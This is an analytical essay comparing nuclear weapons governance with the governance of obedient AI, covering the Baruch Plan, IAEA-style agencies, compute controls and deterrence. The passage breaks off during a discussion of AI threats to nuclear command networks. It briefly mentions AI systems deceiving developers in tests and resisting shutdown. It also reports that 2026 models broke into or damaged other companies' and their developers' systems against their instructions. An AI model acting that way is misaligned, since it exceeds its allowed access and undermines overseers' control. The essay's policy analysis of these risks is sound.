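# Nuclear Weapons and Aligned AI as Political Problems: Which Nuclear-Era Institutions Would Still Apply

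## What is being compared, and what "aligned" assumes

Politicians, company heads and scholars have compared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons for years, and many of their proposals for governing AI borrow from the institutions that states built to manage nuclear weapons. The comparison usually mixes two fears: that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people who run them, and that those people will use the systems against one another. If engineers could make AI do what its controllers intended, would the remaining danger resemble the nuclear standoff, and would the inspections, treaties, threats and hotlines of that standoff still be useful?

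A nuclear warhead already meets the condition because it has no aims of its own. Governments in 1945 worried about who else would get the bomb and what they would do with it, and nobody worried that it would pick its own target. Obedient AI is therefore the kind of AI most like a nuclear weapon, which makes it the fairest case for testing the comparison.

### What alignment removes and what it leaves

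Aligned AI means AI that reliably does what its controller intends, whether that controller is a person, company or state. The definition deliberately does not require the controller to be decent, lawful or wise. A system that helped a dictator find and arrest his opponents, as he wished, would count as aligned. Some writers reserve the word for systems that serve humanity as a whole, but that usage assumes that most of the political problem is already solved.

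Control can come in layers. A company that rents out its model sets limits, and the model follows a customer's instructions only within those limits. The company is then the controller, because the model follows the company's intentions when they conflict with the customer's. A government that can compel the company may control both.

The assumption removes the risk of an AI system that pursues goals nobody gave it, deceives its developers during tests or resists being switched off. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls these autonomy risks. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) lists them separately from "misuse for destruction" by small actors, chiefly with biological and cyber weapons, and "misuse for seizing power" by large ones, which could end in AI-enabled totalitarianism (both labels quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced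 AI*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew a similar line before the UN Security Council in September 2026, naming the loss of human control as one major risk and the excessive concentration of power as another, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI* (2026). Alignment addresses the loss of control but not the concentration of power, which it may make easier.

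War remains possible between states with aligned AI, because alignment is a relation between a system and its own controller and does not extend to the controller's enemy. The two states still have borders and allies to quarrel over, and each system will plan, spy and fight for its own side. Both systems may do exactly what their controllers want while the conflict escalates further than either controller wanted.

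The risk of domination also remains with aligned AI, because it doesn't depend on the AI disobeying anyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with a population of a hundred million, including ten million working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture and ten million on weapons research. He writes that a nation three years behind the leader in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. This is a forecast, and much of it depends on how fast superior planning can be turned into factories and hardware. The severity of the danger would depend on whether one controller leads, two rivals are level or many actors have the technology.

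Alignment partly protects against misuse by small groups. If a few companies control the capable systems and do not want them to help make a pathogen, aligned systems will refuse, however a customer words the request. That protection lasts only as long as the companies keep control, because a system aligned to a terrorist group would help that group.

Obedient AI increases the risk of a seizure of power at home. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd or annul an election has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Amodei imagines a fully automated drone army carrying out unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to. He proposes making autonomous weapons answer to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, perhaps with an "off switch" held by judges or a legal review panel. In the terms used above, this would change the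 controller from a single commander to a constitutional order. He has the same worry about companies, citing the East India Company as a precedent, and doubts that it is safe to entrust AI wholly to either governments or firms.

Nuclear history offers little help with the risk that rulers will use AI against their own citizens. A warhead is useless for arresting journalists or reading citizens' messages, and nuclear-era institutions regulate what states do to one another. The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is closest for war and domination between states.

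Real systems do not yet meet the assumption. Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (2026), published by the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that during 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into or damaged systems belonging to other companies or to their own developers, even where the models "knew" they should not. Assuming that alignment is solved helps show which problems would remain.

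### The nuclear order in brief

Fission is the splitting of heavy atoms, which releases energy along with particles that split further atoms. Engineers keep this chain reaction steady in a reactor and use the heat, whereas in a bomb it grows uncontrollably within a fraction of a second. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state that wants to make its own needs industrial facilities. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that inspectors can detect even the tiniest traces of this material. Controlling nuclear weapons has therefore largely meant controlling the material.

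The United States built the first nuclear bombs and dropped one each on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. For four years it was the only state that had any. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts that the weapon's destructive power immediately prompted the Baruch Plan, an attempt to place the technology under international control through the United Nations. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

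Over the next two decades both sides acquired second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to respond to it. Many of these weapons were on submarines. Neither side could then destroy the other without being destroyed in return. Preventing an attack by threatening to strike back is called deterrence by retaliation, and the situation in which both powers faced this threat became known as mutual assured destruction.

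States created agencies and treaties as the nuclear threat grew. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and uses a system of inspection and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian material to make them. Afina and Lewis call the safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, while Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* (2023) points to North Korea, which expelled the inspectors and left the agency in 1994. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members renounced such weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would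 negotiate towards disarmament. From 1972, Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties that capped, and later cut, their long-range nuclear forces. The last, New START, expired in February 2026.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles, some 83 per cent of them Russian or American, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the stockpiled number roughly 130 higher than a year before. Nine states is a low number after eighty years, mostly because, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of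 Non-Proliferation*, the great majority of states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. But the non-proliferation order is weakening. In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference closed without an agreed document for the third time running, and SIPRI expects the long decline in the world total of warheads to reverse.

### Training, weights and compute

The nuclear order centres on fissile material, but any counterpart for AI has to work with chips, data and files. Today's leading AI systems are models, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called the model weights. Developers produce these numbers by training. The model attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over enormous quantities of data. Training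 the most capable models occupies large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. "Compute" usually means both those chips and the calculation they perform.

Training produces a file of numbers. To run the model, an operator loads the file onto chips, which use the numbers to compute outputs from new inputs. Running a single copy takes far less compute than training did, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

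Unlike plutonium, model weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place, so the inventory checks that find missing plutonium would not detect the theft. Alignment does not protect the original owner either, because a state that steals the weights can train the model further to serve itself instead.

Chips are the nearest thing AI has to a scarce physical ingredient. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares them to enriched uranium, since no model can exist without them, and estimates that the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's compute. After training, the number of chips an operator has also determines how many copies of the model can work at once, and for how long. Amodei's hundred million geniuses are in effect a hundred million copies, and an operator with the same weights but a tenth of the chips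 could run about ten million. This kind of power varies by degree, and the operator can move it from one job to another within minutes.

The amount of compute a dangerous model needs is not fixed either, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs has not required yearly revision. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) describes a regulatory framework from Anthropic that would apply to developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and also pass a threshold of AI revenue or research spending. Anthropic wants these criteria reviewed at least yearly, with an eventual move to measures of capability, because it expects the compute needed for dangerous models to drop.

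The other difference is in how the technologies are used. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy, and the same weights on the same chips can draft contracts or plan air strikes, depending on the instructions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article finds a sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes and no analogue to it in AI. The nuclear distinction may be less sharp than the article suggests, since enrichment plants can serve both reactors and bombs, but a reactor can't be turned into a weapon just by changing its instructions.

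### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

Altman's version concerns an institution. In May 2023 he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably come to need "something like an IAEA" for AI far beyond human ability. Their proposed authority would cover every project above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable. Altman returned to the idea in New Delhi in February 2026, where he also warned against dangerous centralisation, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

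In October 2026 Altman described to his staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026). Long Yue gives the details. The first proposal, which Altman leans towards, is an IAEA-style body that enforces safety standards. The second would in effect merge the leading laboratories into a single institution modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. In the third, the first company whose AI can improve itself uses the resulting wealth to deprive every rival of chips. Altman told his employees that this was plainly bad and that he mentioned it for completeness. The third proposal also fairly describes what a sole lead in aligned AI might look like, since it works only if the AI does what its owner wants.

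An agency like the one Altman describes would mostly test whether AI systems are safe. An aligned system could pass even if a government meant to use it for conquest. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, take the behaviour of uranium for granted and check what the state is doing with it. Only the parts of OpenAI's proposal that restrict deployment and set levels of security come close to this kind of check on states.

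Amodei is more guarded than his best-known phrases suggest. In June 2026 he proposed regulating AI like aviation for now, with mandatory third-party tests and government power to block a release. He thought the strongest systems might later, "perhaps relatively soon", come to look like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and call for stricter rules, which he did not specify. On relations between states, he makes the nuclear comparison without qualification. He calls AI "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", and wants democracies to share chips among themselves while denying them to adversaries. The Decoder reads this as Cold War logic applied to AI. His comparison with nuclear weapons is more relevant to aligned AI than his comparison with nuclear materials, because it assumes that AI systems work for whichever nation runs them.

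Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips in question, rejects the comparison. When Amodei likened selling AI chips to China to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons, Huang called the analogy "lunacy" and argued that China already had the computing power for major AI development, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that he called such comparisons "stupid" when speaking to Stanford students. Huang has an interest in selling more chips abroad. Amodei has interests too, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected his June proposals to revive the charge that Anthropic wants strict rules in order to lock in its own dominance. Huang's point about China bears on whether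 denying it chips can work, but doesn't address how dangerous those chips are.

The scholarly critics have less of a commercial stake. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), mainly object that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as fissile material. Afina and Lewis made a related argument two years earlier, and added that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That second argument is weaker now that Amodei can cite Claude Mythos Preview, his own company's model. He takes its skill at cyberattack as proof that AI has become a tool of national strategic importance, though this is still far from a threat to the human species.

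Their argument about containment has held up better. Software is easy to copy, leaves no radioactive trace and has many harmless uses, whether or not it obeys its controller. This is a strong objection to any institution that works by keeping a material out of people's hands, but a much weaker one to a hotline between two capitals, which doesn't require control over materials.

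## How to judge whether a nuclear institution would still work

Asking whether each nuclear institution could still do its job is more useful than arguing about whether AI is like the bomb, as people often do. AI resembles the bomb in some ways but not others, and different institutions relied on different features of the bomb. The test for each institution has five steps.

1. Name the problem that the institution solved, or that its designers meant it to solve.
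2. List the facts about the weapon, and about the politics of the time, that made the institution work.
3. Ask whether aligned AI supplies each of those facts. The answer may depend on whether one controller has the most capable aligned AI (a sole lead), two hostile powers have it (two rivals) or many actors have it (wide spread).
4. Where a fact is missing, look for something else that could do the same job.
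5. Give a verdict: the institution works, works if altered, fails, or solves a problem that no longer exists.

The last of these verdicts is different from failure, which leaves the danger in place so that somebody has to find another way to deal with it. If engineers solved alignment, an agency that only checked whether AI systems obeyed their developers would have nothing to do, and governments could close it without replacing it.

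The three cases matter because the politics around a weapon change as more states acquire it, so an institution that suits one case may be useless in another. American officials drew up the plan for international ownership when the United States had a sole lead, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals as two rivals, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an attempt to prevent wide spread. President Kennedy had feared such spread, predicting that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the bomb by the 1970s (quoted in Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*).

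### Why a list of differences refutes nothing by itself

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of early attempts to control the bomb, list the main ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology in its first years. Private companies develop most AI, people already use it all over the world, its risks are harder to picture, and its progress is harder for outsiders to verify. These differences are real, but each one matters to a particular nuclear institution only if that institution relied on the fact that has changed. Private ownership, for example, would be a serious obstacle to a plan under which governments hand over their own laboratories, but it would matter less to a threat of retaliation between two governments that can each command their companies' systems.

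Zaidi and Dafoe expected AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear accidents because AI systems are complex and adaptive. This difference matters much less once AI is aligned, but another matters more. A state with a secure second-strike force gains little strategically from further warheads, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being worth having. Horowitz and Kahn make a related argument in AI Frontiers that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position in the world, while the value of AI increases gradually. This gradual increase is a problem for any treaty that divides states into those with the technology and those without it, but it may be harmless for other institutions.

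Lists of similarities between nuclear technology and AI are just as weak a basis for judging whether an institution would still work. Both technologies are powerful, frightening and useful in civilian life, as is much of modern chemistry, but these traits don't determine whether an inspector could find a hidden stock.

### What scholars have taken from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs in English, then checked the reference lists of the works she had chosen. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without properly examining a nuclear case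 or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

She sorts the works into four problem areas: the early development and governance of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation mostly cover how to prevent accidents and who should pay for them, so they have little bearing on what the controllers of aligned AI might do to one another.

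Her central finding is that scholars draw concepts and warnings from the comparison, as well as models to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, reworked the concept of mutual assured destruction into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which countries would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. Toby Ord took a warning from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project, concluding that secrecy would give a leading AI developer little extra time for safety work. She also found that the comparison widens the range of ideas people are willing to discuss, because serious officials once considered giving the bomb to an international body.

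Hatz's selection rules favour this result, because they exclude critics who dismiss the comparison in general terms without working through a nuclear case. The finding describes how scholars use the comparison and doesn't show that their advice is sound. It is still a good reply to anyone who thinks the comparison is worthless unless the two technologies are closely alike, because it is useful to know whether a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

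### How much the nuclear record proves

The second step needs a check because an institution can easily get credit for a good outcome that had some other cause. Ankit Panda, who presents a podcast on nuclear dangers, and Christopher David LaRoche, a nuclear policy fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this problem in Foreign Affairs in September 2026. In their essay, which Minval.az published in Russian, they argue that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons overrate the nuclear order by crediting it with successes that are still disputed and may not last.

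Panda and LaRoche attribute much of the bomb's slow spread to pressure, force and cost. South Korea and Taiwan dropped early weapons programmes after the United States offered them protection and access to markets, and threatened to withdraw military support if they refused. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the expense, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand the pressure and got the bomb.

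In discussing the absence of nuclear war, the essay cites the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In its view, Washington and Moscow were then one or two decisions away from nuclear war. American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces there, and a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, warns in its headline that luck can run out.

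Defenders of the nuclear record concede that it is mixed but think the outcomes are too good to dismiss. Vermeer counts some "unequivocal successes". No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and only ten of the dozens of states that could have built or acquired them did so. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. States also spread civilian nuclear power while slowing the spread of weapons. Asterisk argues more broadly that nuclear history is a counterexample to the common belief that powerful technologies inevitably spread widely.

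The two sides largely agree on what happened but disagree about why. Luck can't easily explain why dozens of governments separately decided against the bomb over several decades, though cost and American pressure may explain more of those decisions than any treaty does. Luck may account for much of the absence of nuclear war, because that depended on a few crises, any of which could have ended differently.

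Zaidi and Dafoe face the same difficulty, that history ran only once, and advise against treating the final outcome as the main evidence. They look instead at how officials formed beliefs and made decisions along the way. Applying the test therefore means looking for an occasion when the institution changed what a government did.

### The 1946 plans for international ownership

The attempt to place the bomb under international ownership is a useful first case because it failed, so nobody will credit it with a success that was really luck. The problem was that one state had the bomb, others would have it within years, and few people wanted to give up the civilian benefits they expected from atomic energy. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, senior managers of American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

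In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspecting national facilities would never be enough. The committee's report in March therefore proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every activity with a military use. States could keep their civilian research and power stations, which the authority would supply with "denatured" fuel, supposedly useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was.

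The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no state would be far behind if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in phases once the authority existed. The report set no date by which the United States had to stop making bombs.

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it harsher. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately left out enforcement and the veto held by the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Baruch proposed that violators face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and that no state be able to use a veto to escape it. He also wanted private companies to do the mining and refining.

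The order of the steps probably mattered more than the veto. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, about which the Americans knew little, and had the United States give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could collect the information and then withdraw having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Atomic Energy Commission would decide when each stage was complete, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, and a Soviet physicist advising his country's delegation expected any such body to be American in practice.

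Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months. Only then, according to OSTI's *International Control*, would they consider how to verify compliance. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. This would have disarmed the United States in return for a promise. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

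### Whether a fairer plan could have succeeded

One online essay, *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, says the United States offered to give up its advantage and the Soviet Union refused because it wanted the technology for itself. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose 2025 report Hatz summarises, instead think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that no AI agreement will seem fair to rivals if it locks in one country's lead.

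Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic. They think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, because the obstacles on each side reinforced those on the other. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting in foreign inspectors, who could have located targets for an American attack. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. American officials wanted the bomb to protect Europe after sending most of their army home, and many expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 Washington was negotiating only for propaganda, and Moscow had a similar interest. Historians have written far less about the Soviet side,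 so the claims about Stalin are less certain than those about Truman's government.

A fair plan was probably necessary, then, but it would not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement. One of their examples is equality between the two powers in both conventional and nuclear forces, which would have made it easier to find concessions of equal value. Washington proposed international ownership when the two sides were least equal. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other.

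### A joint international project for aligned AI

According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly revive the Acheson-Lilienthal concept of international control from 1946. Others want a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, much like the merger of leading companies that Altman described to his staff. Members would give up much less under the CERN model. CERN gives countries the use of equipment that few could afford alone, and they remain free to do physics at home. If an AI laboratory worked the same way, national projects would continue alongside it and keep competing. To end that competition, the joint project would have to be the only one, as the Atomic Development Authority was meant to be.

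A leader in aligned AI would have to surrender far more than the 1946 plans required of the United States, which had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947 and no large civilian nuclear industry. It would give up its most capable models, the chips to run them and the income from both. Companies own most of these, so a government would first need legal power over them. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the more urgent work. Another reason to settle the domestic question first is that Congress was fighting in 1946 over military or civilian control of atomic energy, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the fight probably made international control a more partisan issue.

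Alignment also removes one of the best reasons for joining a joint AI project. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a selfish interest in handing the work to a cautious joint project. If its AI reliably obeys, the danger falls mostly on countries that don't control it, and the leading country has less to gain from sharing. That country might still join if it expected to be overtaken or feared a war over its lead. The planners of 1946 could also count on public horror at Hiroshima, but Panda and LaRoche observe that AI has had no comparable moment.

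The rival would have good reason to doubt the leader's offer, because a government could hand over its model weights and secretly keep a copy. Handing over chips would be more convincing. The joint project could count the chips it received, although it would still need inspectors to look for others. Hidden weights are of limited use without chips, so the offer would have to centre on compute.

The order of steps would cause the same problem as before. If the rival had to disclose its data centres first, it would give away a list of targets while the leader went on training better models. The leader also could not credibly promise to stop at the end, when it would be even stronger. Negotiators could reduce these risks by having both sides halt training on the first day and transfer their chips in batches.

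Horowitz and Kahn count AI's gradual value against the nuclear comparison, but it makes bargaining easier here. A state either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas it can give up AI capability in stages by surrendering batches of chips. Two evenly matched rivals could surrender equal batches. A sole leader with ten times the chips would want both sides to surrender equal percentages, which would preserve its lead until the last batch. Its rival would see the same problem the Soviet Union saw in the Baruch Plan, which let the United States keep its bombs until international controls were in place.

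The members would also have to settle whose instructions the joint system follows, a question that would not have arisen for uranium in an international store. An aligned system serves its controller, so a majority of members in control could turn it on the minority. This would revive the quarrel over the veto in a more serious form. Aligned AI may offer a remedy that the diplomats of 1946 lacked. Engineers could build a system that carries out major instructions only when both powers consent, and by assumption it would follow that rule reliably. The rival would still need proof that the builders had not secretly trained it to serve one side, because a system can be perfectly aligned with a controller whom outsiders can't identify. Neither power could safely trust a finished model donated by the other, so engineers from both countries would have to train the system together from the start.

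The Acheson-Lilienthal precaution against collapse would apply fairly well to a joint AI project, since each member could host a similar number of chips and hold a full copy of the weights. But a state that seized a uranium plant after a breakdown in the 1940s would have needed time to make bombs with it, whereas each member of an AI project could run the most capable system the same day.

If one actor has a sole lead, international ownership of aligned AI fails for much the same reasons as in 1946, and the leader has even less incentive to share. If two rivals are level, it could work if it were changed to include joint control of compute, steps taken at the same time, and a system that needs both powers' consent. Each side would also have to be able to check the other's chips. If many actors already hold the weights, it fails because no authority can monopolise them, though one might still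 control the chips needed to train later models.

Failure would probably show in the national programmes before it showed in the talks. The American and Soviet bomb projects continued unhindered throughout the 1946 negotiations. If governments discuss a joint AI project while their companies go on buying chips at the same rate, they probably don't expect the project to happen.

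## Deterrence by threat of retaliation

After the 1946 talks failed, the United States and the Soviet Union fell back on threats of retaliation. Such threats have a great practical advantage over international ownership because they require no signed agreement. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call nuclear deterrence central to why the superpowers never fought a total war. Panda and LaRoche would give it less credit.

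The reasoning behind deterrence is almost as old as the bomb. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the military had until then existed chiefly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point).

Aligned AI might serve as a deterrent itself, or it might ruin the deterrent that nuclear states already have.

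### What a retaliatory threat needs

A threat of retaliation restrains an attacker only under five conditions:

- Part of the defender's force must survive the attack. The United States spreads its nuclear weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain has only submarines, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks.
- The surviving part must be able to do damage that no government would accept. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.
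- The defender must know who attacked. Satellites that look for the hot flare of a missile launch help to settle this.
- Both sides must recognise the same acts as an attack. Nobody would argue over whether a nuclear explosion in Chicago counted.
- The attacker must believe that the defender would really retaliate.

Nuclear weapons meet the first four conditions fairly well. The last is harder to meet, because retaliation can't bring back a destroyed city, and a leader might see no point in it. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment summarises the view of the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis that contests between nuclear states depend less on which side is stronger than on which cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. A state therefore only has to show that a quarrel might escalate out of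 control, not that it would calmly choose to destroy the world over a border. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough.

The threat of nuclear retaliation does little to deter smaller acts of aggression, since few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a minor raid. This gap is usually called the "stability-instability paradox," an idea associated with the political scientist Glenn Snyder. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* disputes the theory's claim that nuclear weapons keep such fighting from escalating, and warns that low-level clashes between nuclear states make an unintended nuclear detonation more likely.

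### AI as the deterrent

Suppose a state without nuclear weapons threatened to use its aligned AI to retaliate against any attack. Its model weights would be more likely to survive the attack than any missile, because it could hide copies in a dozen countries at almost no cost. But the largest collections of chips for running the model sit in big, fixed buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity, and an enemy could destroy these before the state retaliated. The state could scatter its chips among many small sites, but it would then have less compute at each and more sites to power.

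The damage from a retaliatory cyberattack would also be hard to guarantee. A warhead that arrives will wreck a city however well its residents have prepared, but a cyberattack works only until the victim fixes the vulnerability it exploits. A victim with its own aligned AI would be searching for such vulnerabilities constantly. Winter-Levy explains that an attacker can't test malware against an enemy's real nuclear command network without seeming to start a war, and that staying inside the network for long risks discovery. A state holding a cyberattack in reserve for retaliation would face both problems.

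Advertising the threat would weaken it further, because a state that demonstrates a cyber weapon shows its enemies which vulnerabilities to repair. When a state tests a nuclear bomb, its enemies learn that the bomb works but can do little about it.

It is also unclear what the threat would be meant to prevent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), governments see AI as a source of economic power, military advantage and scientific capability. A lead in these areas builds up month by month. A rival might design better drones in March, cheaper ones in June and a faster way to make them in September, without doing anything that looks like an attack. The first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, left radioactive particles that American and British weather aircraft caught on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials didn't want to believe the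 result. The Modern War Institute doubts that anything comparable will reveal when a rival's AI becomes decisive.

A threat to bomb a country because its AI had improved would be hard to believe and would come too late if the improvement was already decisive. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would try to avoid both problems by threatening sabotage earlier, which makes the strategy a form of prevention.

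There is a serious case that aligned AI could also provide a retaliatory deterrent. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* holds that new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons. Aligned AI could do this indirectly, by designing a pathogen, commanding a million armed drones or keeping a country's power and water off through a winter. Any of these could kill as many people as a nuclear attack, and a state that could reliably do one of them after being attacked would have a deterrent.

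Drones, blackouts and pathogens are hard to rely on for retaliation after suffering an attack. Drones need depots and factories that survive, a blackout depends on a flaw that the enemy hasn't yet fixed, and a pathogen may spread back to the country that released it. Weapons that are powerful in a first attack but vulnerable to one give both sides a reason to attack first. Second-strike forces have the opposite effect, because a government that is sure its submarines will survive doesn't need to attack first.

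### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

Even if AI can't replace the nuclear deterrent, it may make the deterrent ineffective. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, describe three ways an attacker could try to avoid retaliation: destroy every enemy weapon at once (a "splendid first strike"), cut the command networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the enemy launches. They think AI will help with all three, but that none is likely to succeed.

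Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellite radar that detects surface wakes. It could also direct fleets of underwater drones. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that these drones are small, short of power and hard to communicate with under water. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better software.

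From the 1960s to the 1980s the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says the tracking never came close to allowing a disarming strike. He also cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

Missile trucks are easier to find, because AI is already good at tasks like recognising them in satellite pictures. An attacker wouldn't need a truck's exact position. It could bombard the area where the truck might be, and AI could shrink that area until the attacker had enough warheads to cover it. However, the defender has inexpensive remedies, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, sending fewer radio signals or driving faster. Horowitz adds that the attacker would have to follow all the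 trucks at once, pass their positions to its forces and hit them before they moved.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more worried about cyberattacks on command networks. AI does nothing to help a bomb reach bunkers, some of which lie 700 metres down in rock. But the American command system has more than 150 components by Lalwani's count and more than 250 by the Modern War Institute's, and outsiders can't judge how many of them AI might break into. Even an attack that disabled the whole system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

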